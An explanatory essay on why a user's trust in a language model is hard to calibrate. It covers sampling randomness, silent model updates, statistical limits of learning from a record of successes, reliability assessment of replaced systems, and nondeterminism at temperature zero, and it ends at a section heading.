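# Why trust calibration breaks for non-deterministic, rapidly changing language models

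## What it means to calibrate trust in a language model

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how well that system performs. The idea comes from research on operators of industrial and workplace automation, who had to decide when to leave a machine to its work. Users of language models now face the same decision. These AI systems produce text in reply to requests, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Suppose an accountant has asked such an assistant twenty questions about tax deadlines, checked every answer against the official guidance, and found them all right. When a twenty-first question comes up, the accountant must decide whether to spend ten minutes checking the answer or risk a wrong date that would cost a client a fine.

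After a pocket calculator gets twenty sums right, hardly anyone checks the next one. A language model's past correct answers are weaker evidence that its next answer will be right. The same question can get a different answer tomorrow, the company may have replaced the model overnight, and the answer shows little about how the model reached it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The standard account of trust in machines, Lee and See's review *Trust in Automation* (2004), defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, the act of using what the system produces. Trust and reliance don't always go together. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves, and an accountant with forty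 returns to file by midnight may use an answer without much trusting it. The most widely used definition of trust, which Lee and See take from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is closer to action. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The difference between the definitions matters little here, and trust can mean a willingness to depend on a system, and so to risk its errors, because one expects it to do well.

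Trustworthiness is a property of the system. Chien and Danks (2025), in *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, treat it as relative to a person with particular values in a particular setting, and as independent of whether that person trusts the system. They also define trust more strictly than Lee and See do. In their view, a trusted party must act in order to support the other's values, so interests that merely happen to coincide are not enough. Since software may lack the mental states this seems to require, they consider counting the designers, developers and regulators around it as part of the trusted party. The accountant's problem is narrower and depends mostly on how well the system performs the task at hand.

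Lee and See define calibrated trust as trust that matches what a system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. They give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They call trust that falls short of capability distrust, and cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) prefers "undertrust" for language models, because the word draws attention to what an overcautious user misses.

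*CRiDiT* (2026), a design for a system that tracks trust during use, measures calibration by subtraction. Let *H* be an estimate of the person's trust and *M* an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness, on the same scale, and let Δ = *H* − *M*. Trust is well calibrated when |Δ| ≤ τ, too high when Δ > τ and too low when Δ < −τ, where τ is a tolerance that should be smaller for riskier work. The hard part is estimating *M*. For the accountant, it would be something like the share of questions resembling the twenty-first that the assistant gets right, and the accountant doesn't know that share.

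It is also not enough for trust to match capability on average. Lee and See add two properties: resolution, or how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and specificity, or whether trust attaches to the right function at the right time. Suppose the assistant is right 99% of the time on domestic deadlines and 60% of the time on foreign ones, and three-quarters of the questions are domestic. An accountant who expects it to be right about 90% of the time on any question is close to its overall accuracy, but trusts it too little on domestic deadlines and too much on foreign ones.

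Calibrated trust is also hard to measure. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, yet researchers commonly measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance by counting how often people follow the system's advice. Such a count can miss the cause of the trust, because someone who follows good advice because of its pleasant tone gets the same score as someone who has grounds for following it.

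### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is then drawn at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the request and the text so far.

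Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The model first gives every candidate token a raw score *z*. Software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and converts them to probabilities, so that candidate *i* gets

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

Lowering the temperature (*T*) widens the gaps between candidate words' probabilities and raising it narrows them, but the words' ranking stays the same. In an example from Neo4j's teaching page *GenAI and GraphRAG*, three candidate words have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at a temperature of 1. The leading word's probability rises to 86.7% at 0.5 and falls to 50.6% at 2.

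Small chances of picking a different token add up over a long answer. If the likeliest token had a 99% chance at each of 200 steps, only about 13% of runs would take it every time. Much of the resulting variation is harmless. In Chien and Danks's example, someone who asks an image generator for a grilled cheese sandwich may not care if the bread or the direction of the cut differs from one picture to the next. But the accountant does care if one run gives 31 January and another gives 28 February.

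Setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model's results fully deterministic, according to Real Python's *temperature*, a glossary entry for programmers, partly because the arithmetic can shift slightly with the other requests a server is handling. Developers can also no longer use the setting with some of the newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave it out.

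Before answering, the model writes out step-by-step reasoning, which users may see in full, in summary or not at all. Under the default settings in Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Fable 5, customers pay for the reasoning text but do not receive it. Even when the text is visible, its faithfulness, meaning how far it states what actually led to the answer, remains in question.

### The layers of a deployed product

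The accountant always uses a product built around a model, never the model alone. The model's weights are the numbers that training produced. The company adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed ahead of the user's request. Filters screen requests and answers for dangerous content. A router may pick which of several models replies, and tools let the model search the web or run code.

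Any of these layers can change while the product keeps its name, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list examples for most of them. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make it more conversational. On 11 March, it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing conversations with them continued with newer models. A week later, GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback for paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name and removed canvas, a workspace for writing and code.

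The notes also record that on 10 January OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends reasoning on two settings and unintentionally shortened it on a third, called Extended. OpenAI restored the Extended time on 4 February. The unintended change appears in the notes only under the February entry, so for more than three weeks it seems to have been a silent update, which is a change to a system's behaviour without a public notice tied to a version and date.

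Developers who reach models through a programming interface can ask for more stability by requesting a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, instead of an alias, which is a stable name that the provider can point at a new snapshot. The name alone may not show whether it is a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated entry under "snapshots and aliases". According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, although neither name has a date, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. Anthropic keeps a snapshot's weights fixed but may still change the router, safety filters and sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

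### When a track record can guide trust

Twenty good answers help a user predict the quality of the twenty-first if the system hasn't changed, the new task resembles the old ones, and the user could tell good answers from bad ones. A pocket calculator comes close to meeting all three conditions, but each is in doubt for a language model.

When a model's version changes, a user's record of how it performed may no longer apply. The old record often errs on the safe side because companies tend to replace models with better ones, but a model that is better on average can be worse at a particular task, and habits learned on one version can fail on the next. Anthropic found that an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning at length but did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than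 earlier models to stop and ask a question instead of making an assumption. Lee and See argue that trust should follow changes over time, but users can adjust their trust this way only if they can notice the changes.

Success on one task is an uncertain guide to success on a similar one, partly because a model's ability is uneven. Chien and Danks point out that a system that reliably produces pictures of sandwiches may not do well with pictures of people. Likewise, a model that gets domestic tax deadlines right may get foreign ones wrong, however similar the two tasks look to an accountant. Even when the question is identical, the model samples a new answer each time. Chien and Danks imagine a system that produces something unusual once in every 10,000 outputs. Someone who has seen twenty outputs has about a 0.2% chance of having seen the fault. They see more promise in auditors, who can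 observe for longer and more widely than any one user, but they doubt that even auditors could easily cover every context in which behaviour might differ.

Few users would check all twenty answers, as the accountant did. A user who doesn't check will count plausible errors as successes, so more experience will strengthen the mistaken trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of invented clinical facts and wrong drug doses, which people without medical training cannot easily spot. Users may learn very little from experience without feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the UK each judged 15 outputs of a system that classifies skin lesions, while only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The researchers expected participants' trust to become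 better calibrated over the 15 cases, but it did not. Fifteen cases are few, and the system was an image classifier, so the result applies to chat assistants only by analogy.

This is harder when the assistant's reasons are hidden, because the user also can't tell how closely a new task resembles earlier ones. Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: a system's performance, the process it uses, and the purpose its designers built it for. If the accountant knew that the assistant had looked up each deadline in the current official guidance, twenty successes would be good evidence that it could answer the next question the guidance covers. If the dates came from patterns in old training text, the same successes would be much weaker evidence that it could answer a question about a rule that changed last month. A user who doesn't know the process has to rely on performance, and Lee and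 See report that trust based on a single ground tends to be fragile.

### The model's own confidence

"Calibration" has a second meaning in this field that is easily confused with the first. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use it for the fit between a model's confidence and its correctness. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. This doesn't depend on what users believe, so a user may overtrust even a perfectly calibrated model by ignoring its low confidence in an answer.

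Still, good confidence signals would help the accountant. If two models are each right 90% of the time, the one that flags its doubtful answers is far more useful, because its user knows where to spend the ten minutes. Calibration alone does not guarantee useful flags. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. The signal lacks discrimination, which is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

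A language model's confidence can appear in its token probabilities, in a statement such as "I am 80% sure", or in hedging and refusals, and these signals can disagree. Users of a chat assistant see only the words. Developers may also see only the words, because OpenAI tells them to drop requests for token probabilities, along with the temperature setting, when GPT-6 reasons. Published figures don't help much either, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

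Several kinds of evidence help show how far users can rely on a model's track record. Probability theory limits what anyone can conclude from a run of successes. Repeated runs measure how much answers vary when nothing else changes, and comparisons of versions measure what an update improves and breaks. Audits of deployed services test whether outsiders can detect a change. Tests of written reasoning check whether the steps a model shows are the ones that produced its answer. Experiments with people show how users form and revise their expectations, and reports of faulty updates show what companies missed and what users noticed. Evaluation sampling, in which testers run a model on many chosen tasks, often several times each, can estimate success rates and expose rare failures that a single user would be unlikely to encounter.

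## Theory: what a record of past successes can support

The twenty correct answers the accountant got from the assistant are evidence about the twenty-first, and probability theory can quantify how strong that evidence is. The simplest calculation assumes exchangeability, which means that past and future cases are alike enough for their order not to matter. The accountant can then treat the assistant as if it had one fixed, unknown success rate and try to estimate it.

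### Updating a success rate

Statisticians call the usual method Beta-Bernoulli updating. The user starts with an expected success rate *p*₀ and a weight *S*, the number of past cases that expectation is worth. After *c* successes and *f* failures, the new estimate is

(*S* *p*₀ + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses this rule as the benchmark for what people should learn from watching an AI system succeed and fail. But the people in its data often did not change their stated belief.

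An accountant with no idea how good the assistant is might start with an estimated success rate of 50% and give that estimate the weight of two cases. Twenty successes in a row raise the estimate to 21/22, or about 95%. A sceptic who gives the same 50% the weight of ten cases reaches only 83%. After 300 straight successes the two estimates are 99.7% and 98.4%, so the starting belief matters much less, but few people check 300 answers.

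The chance of success is lower for a plan that needs many answers to be right. With the accountant's starting belief, the chance that the next *m* answers are all right after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After twenty correct answers, the chance that the next 21 are also correct is one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same pattern for programs that run continuously. If an observer starts with no beliefs about the failure rate and sees a program run for *t* hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t* hours without one.

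### What a clean record rules out

An estimate of 95% is a best guess, and a cautious user also wants to know how bad the assistant could be despite its clean record. If it fails at a rate *q*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. An assistant with a higher failure rate than this would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time.

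| Correct answers in a row | Best guess at the failure rate | Highest failure rate still plausible | Time needed at 20 requests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 14% | 1 day |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5 days |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 50 days |
| 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.01% | about 4 years |

Only a record as long as the last row's would rule out the once-in-10,000 fault that Chien and Danks imagine. The figures also apply only if the user checked every answer and found no mistakes. One error among 300 answers raises the plausible failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

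A low failure rate can still mean frequent failures for someone who asks a lot of questions. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* uses as 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, where *q* is the failure rate per use. At a failure rate of 1%, an accountant who asks 20 questions a day has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong answer on a given day and a 63% chance in a five-day week.

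The table treats each answer as an independent test, which overstates the evidence. Twenty questions about one country's filing dates are closer to one test repeated, because an assistant that knows the rules will answer nearly all of them correctly. If any two outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, twenty answers would estimate the success rate about as precisely as four independent ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive bounds for failure-free tests that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

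### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers encountered the same arithmetic in aircraft software decades ago. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

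Fixing faults as they are found doesn't close the gap. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

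A strong initial belief that a system is reliable can shorten the test. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* rule an autonomous car would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) shows that about 75 million miles without a fatal accident are enough for an assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. By the same method, an accountant who is already 90% sure that the assistant fails at most once in 1,000 questions needs 83 clean answers, instead of 300, to be 95% sure that it fails at most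 once in 100.

Most of that confidence was there before the test, so it needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a developer's good history justifies less confidence than people think. If a company's last five models have all been good at tax questions, the Beta-Bernoulli rule gives the sixth a 6/7 chance of being good too, assuming it is the same kind of product as the others. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

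Chat assistants are easier to test than flight controls because testers can run them much faster than people use them. In Butler and Finelli's calculations, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years if the system handles one input a day in real use and the tester can run ten a second. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test itself could be trusted. If one in 1,000 entries in an answer key is wrong, no number of runs against that key will show that a model fails only once in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper, since what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence.

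### What an average hides

Even if the accountant knew the assistant's exact success rate, they still wouldn't know which answers to check. Model A might succeed 90% of the time on every task, while model B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both would score about 90% on a test that runs each task once.

A user can learn where B fails. After B gets a few foreign deadlines wrong, the accountant starts looking those up and uses B for everything else, where it makes no mistakes. This works only if the failures follow a pattern that the accountant can recognise. A's errors follow no pattern, so however long the accountant uses A, each new answer has the same one-in-ten chance of being wrong, and only checking will catch the error.

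Repetition helps with A but not with B. If the accountant asks A the same question three times and takes the majority answer, it is right 97% of the time, provided the runs go wrong independently. When B is wrong, it gives the same wrong date all three times. Running each task twice is enough to tell the models apart, because A gets one run right and one wrong on about 18% of tasks, which never happens with B. Real models fall somewhere between the two, and experiments with repeated runs measure where they fall.

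Asking a different model for a second opinion may not solve B's problem, because both models can fail on the same tasks. If two models each fail on 10% of tasks and their failures are unrelated, they fail together on only 1%. If the second model fails on half of the tasks the first fails, they fail together on 5%. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams wrote programs for the same job, combining the programs improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures were unrelated. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so a failure by one program makes a failure by the other more likely.

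B's average also depends on who is asking. The assistant that is right on 99% of domestic deadlines and 60% of foreign ones scores 89% for an accountant who asks about foreign deadlines a quarter of the time. If that share rises to half, the score falls to just under 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

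Some errors also do more harm than others. A deadline given a week too early is a nuisance, while one given a week too late means a fine, but a tally of right and wrong answers counts them equally. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a similar problem in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. They looked at the logs of a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous move. They found that a log that records failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

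### When performance drifts

Exchangeability fails if the assistant's success rate changes over time. The rate can change even if the model doesn't, for example because tax rules change after its training ends. Older answers are then weaker evidence of the current rate than recent ones, so a user estimating it has to decide how far back to look.

Suppose the success rate *p* drifts steadily by *d* per request, and the user averages the last *n* answers. Chance contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks as the window gets longer. Staleness contributes an error that grows. The answers in the window are on average about *n*/2 requests old, so the average lags behind the current rate by about *dn*/2. The expected squared error is the sum

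*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *d*²*n*²/4.

Its derivative with respect to *n* is −*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*² + *d*²*n*/2. Setting this to zero gives the best window:

*n* = (2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²)^(1/3).

With a success rate of 90% and a drift of 5 percentage points per 500 requests, *d* is 0.0001 and the best window is about 260 requests, or 13 days at 20 a day. The typical error is then 2.3 points, almost a quarter of the failure rate the accountant is trying to estimate. Averaging 1,000 answers instead raises the error to about 5 points. If the accountant checks only every tenth answer, the model drifts ten times as much between checks, and the error is about 5 points even with the best window.

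The formula also makes the user's position look better than it is, because the user has to know *d* to apply it. Butler and Finelli saw a changing failure rate as a reason for even more testing, because testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each moment that matters.

### When a new version replaces the old one

A sudden replacement is worse than steady drift because the change can be any size. Suppose the success rate drops from 90% to 80% overnight. Five days and 100 questions later, the success rate over the last 260 answers is still 86%. An accountant who knew the date of the change could discard everything before it, but after one day would have only 20 answers, and an estimate from 20 answers is typically off by about 9 points.

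Without the date of the change, the accountant has to detect it from the errors. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% takes about 70 checked answers from the new version, assuming an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a fall from 99% to 98%, which also doubles the error rate, takes about 800.

The average can also stay the same while a new version fails on different tasks. If model B's successor handles foreign deadlines perfectly but gets payroll deadlines wrong, an accountant who relies on experience with model B will waste time checking foreign deadlines and send clients the wrong payroll dates. The accountant can't detect this change from the overall score.

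Frequent replacement also limits the length of any record. If a provider changes the model every two months, an accountant who asks 20 questions a day collects at most about 1,200 answers from one version. Even if all are right, a failure rate of 0.25% remains plausible. No version would last long enough for the four-year record in the table.

### What can carry over to a new version

The strict option is to discard the old record completely. Salako, Strigini and Zhao note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) similarly warns that miles driven before a software update may no longer indicate how safe a vehicle is. Salako and colleagues find the standard's rule too harsh, because small changes can ruin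 a system's reliability but rarely do. The old record therefore remains relevant but deserves less weight, and it is hard to decide how much less.

The Beta-Bernoulli rule can discount old evidence by giving it less weight, so that 300 clean answers from the old version count as, say, 30. But the outcomes don't show whether one-tenth is the right weight. Since the early 2010s, researchers centred on City, University of London, have developed a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation takes the worst result consistent with them. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an early example, in which Strigini and Povyakalo used the method to find the lowest chance that a system's next *m* runs all succeed, given its last *n* successes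 and earlier evidence that it was very reliable.

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to replacements that everyone expects to be better. Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 uses, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. That leaves a 10% chance that it is worse, and the assessor's beliefs don't rule out that it would then fail every time. The worst-case expected failure rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, a hundred times the old rate.

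A little testing removes most of this pessimism, because a system that fails every time can't pass even one test. In a slightly more cautious version of the example, where the assessor is only 99% sure of the old system's rate, ten runs without a failure reduce the worst case from 11% to 0.5%, and a thousand reduce it to just over 0.1%. More runs don't reduce it further unless the assessor has some reason to think the old system might have been perfect.

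They also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is at least as good as the old one can't assume it is cautious to start from their beliefs about the old one. The result can be too optimistic, because the upgrade may have turned what would have been a terrible system into a mediocre one, which is harder to expose because it passes more tests. In one of their examples, this approach gives an expected failure rate of about 0.008% after 10,000 runs without a failure, while the worst case is about 0.014%.

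The argument then depends on the reasons for thinking that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues list several, including better development methods, the removal of known defects and the addition of an independent safety check. For a language model, the safety check is probably the most convincing. A filter that blocks any answer without a matching official source may block some correct answers, but it leaves the rest unchanged, whereas retraining can change any of the model's behaviour. Littlewood and Strigini accept building trust through a series of small improvements only if the parts interact in simple ways that the engineers understand, which is hard to claim for a neural network. They note that even in ordinary software a bad fix can do unlimited damage, and that after many fixes to a large system the next one may be as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

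More evidence about the old system doesn't always help, either. In the driving examples of Salako and colleagues, a longer clean record in the old conditions at first reduces the number of miles the car must drive in the new ones, but once that record passes several hundred million miles, extending it increases the number. This happens because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for a car that is superb in the old conditions and poor in the new, and each extra clean mile in the old conditions makes it more likely that the car is superb there. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the approach to vehicles improved after a period of safe use.

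A practical answer is to trust a new version more as its own record of successes grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this for autonomous vehicles, with the operator starting small and extending the service as safe operation accumulates. The accountant could do something similar, using the formula for a run of successes to keep a 90% chance that a batch of unchecked answers contains no errors. That would allow a batch of two unchecked answers after 20 correct ones, and 33 after 300. Each time the model was replaced, the count would restart at or near zero.

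### Chien and Danks on trust and randomness

All these calculations assume that the user can say what counts as a success, which is easy for a tax deadline but much harder for a cover letter or a picture. Chien and Danks address this difficulty. In their account, trust depends on a person's values, so they ask what a system's outputs reveal about the values behind them.

Chien and Danks think users can often learn very little from a record of past successes. Learning from observation works only if the system has a consistent set of values and its behaviour reliably reflects them. Designers may never have aimed for such consistency, and even in a deterministic system the same action can fit many different values. Random variation makes the values even harder to infer. A long run of good outputs can make a system falsely appear trustworthy, and a single bad one can then make the user doubt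 all the earlier ones. An auditor could in principle use Bayesian inference to work out which values best explain a system's behaviour, but they suspect that the necessary probabilities may be impossible to specify.

Other people's experience can't easily substitute for a user's own. A friend's good results with an assistant are weaker evidence if the assistant might treat the next person differently in the same situation. The friend may also have used a different version, which weakens the evidence further.

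One remedy is to hide the randomness by giving everyone the same answer to the same request. Chien and Danks object that this removes useful variety in creative work and makes one of many acceptable answers look like the only correct one. Fixing the answers would also make factual errors harder to detect. If a company stored model A's first answer to each factual question and repeated it every time, one question in ten would always get the same wrong answer. Users could no longer discover an error by asking again, and the errors would still have no pattern for them to learn.

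Another remedy is to give users a dial for how much variation they will accept. Chien and Danks point out that a single dial mixes up different kinds of variation. Someone might welcome variety in the size of a sandwich but not in how the system interprets "sandwich". Separate dials for interpreting the request, generating the content and selecting the output would require users to understand every stage, and the settings might interact in unexpected ways.

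They therefore refine their definition, calling a system stochastic for a particular user if its outputs vary in ways that matter to that user's values and request, or for reasons beyond the user's knowledge. Their example of the second case is a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather. The designer can predict the fault exactly, but the failures seem random to an owner who doesn't know about it. Similarly, when a company replaces a model overnight, the accountant who doesn't know about the scheduled change can't tell it from random variation.

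Their own proposal is latent value modelling. Analysts would draw a causal diagram that runs from the user's goal to the prompt, through the company's instructions, training data and guardrails, to the output and the user's interpretation of it. They would then estimate which values shape each step and compare the system's values with the user's. They could estimate these values statistically, by finding the ones that best explain the observed behaviour, or experimentally, by changing one component, such as the training data, and holding the rest fixed.

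Chien and Danks acknowledge that the statistical route needs a great deal of data and may turn up hidden variables that don't resemble human values. They also say that the experimental route is unlikely to generalise to all the topics and settings in which people use language models, and that guardrails complicate comparisons between models. They don't test their framework on a working system. It would add little for the accountant, because the relevant value is getting the date right, and a success rate already measures that. It would be more useful where two users could reasonably disagree about whether the same output was good.

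### The comparison with doctors and medicines

People already trust things whose results vary. A drug that helps 60% of patients can be well worth taking, and no doctor is right every time. If a good success rate is enough to justify trust in medicine, it may seem unfair to demand more of a language model.

The comparison with drugs holds when the product stays fixed and someone measures the outcomes. In a clinical trial, researchers give many patients the same compound and record what happens, and later patients take that same compound. A developer can get fairly close to this by testing one model snapshot on a few thousand representative questions with known answers, then staying with it. The snapshot's answers may vary from run to run, but this harms the estimate of its accuracy no more than variation between patients harms a trial's estimate.

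The comparison with a drug trial breaks down when the product changes under the same name. A drug company that altered its compound couldn't rely on the old trial alone. Littlewood and colleagues describe how regulators deal with a milder version of this problem. Under a simplified American procedure for medical devices, a manufacturer must show that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. French railway law requires that a changed system be at least as safe overall as the one before. Users of chat assistants usually get no such demonstration for the tasks they care about. The comparison also fails if nobody learns the outcomes, since a trial without follow-up would provide no evidence about the drug, however many people took it.

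People trust human experts for reasons besides their track record. Chien and Danks note that a patient can reasonably trust a doctor on the first visit because the doctor's role comes with professional standards and certification, which many AI systems have no equivalent of. They also argue that random variation makes a system less suitable for such a role, since people expect a doctor to give the best treatment for a condition whatever the day of the visit. Doctors are inconsistent too, which weakens that argument. Human experts differ more from language models in how they change and where they fail. A tax adviser's ability rarely changes overnight, and an adviser who can handle a cross-border merger almost certainly knows when the return is due. Clients take both for granted, but users can't safely assume either of a language model. A faulty update can also reach every user of a product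 on the same day, whereas one adviser's mistakes affect only that adviser's clients.

A model is easier to assess than a person in one respect. A tester can give the same snapshot of a model the same case a thousand times and get a fresh judgment each time, which nobody could expect from a doctor. Each run starts a new conversation, so the model has no memory of the previous run.

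## Repeated runs: how much answers vary when nothing else changes

A model can answer the same request differently even when the snapshot, prompt and settings stay fixed, because the software normally draws each token at random and the arithmetic behind the probabilities can vary slightly between runs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the random draw as a design choice that makes text more varied and lets a model try several lines of reasoning. On models that still accept a temperature setting, developers can set it to 0 so that the software always takes the most likely token, but the arithmetic can still vary.

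*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compares how often models that judge other models' answers change their verdicts at temperatures of 1 and 0. At 1, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped between repeated trials 13.3% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini's 13.9%. At 0, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Sampling therefore explains most of GPT-4o-mini's inconsistency but less than half of GPT-4.1-mini's. On one of the 29 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still flipped half the time at a temperature of 0.

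*Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that tested models on a graduate economics exam, also notes that some models do not apply a temperature setting of 0. In one case, two identical requests produced the same correct final answer, but the derivations differed token by token. People who use a chat assistant usually can't set the temperature at all, so they get both kinds of variation at once.

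### Why answers vary at a temperature of 0

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains how the remaining variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. If a computer kept only three, it would store the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

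Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. A language model adds long lists of numbers for every token it produces.

The routines that run a language model normally add numbers in a fixed order, as long as the size of the job stays the same. He ran the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and every result was identical down to the last digit. His results show that the order doesn't change for the reason many engineers assumed, which was that graphics processors do thousands of calculations in parallel and the parts finish unpredictably.

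To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, so the rounding differs and the probabilities shift slightly.

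Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce the same outputs. But a user can't see or control the other requests, so the output appears to vary at random. The accountant's question about a filing deadline could get one answer on a quiet Sunday and another on the last afternoon of January, when thousands of people are asking about tax.

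Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so counting different texts overstates how much the variation matters to a reader.

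The company then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new routines were slower, however. On a smaller Qwen3 model running on one processor, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the new routines, or 42 seconds after the engineers improved one of them.

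### When a rounding difference changes the answer

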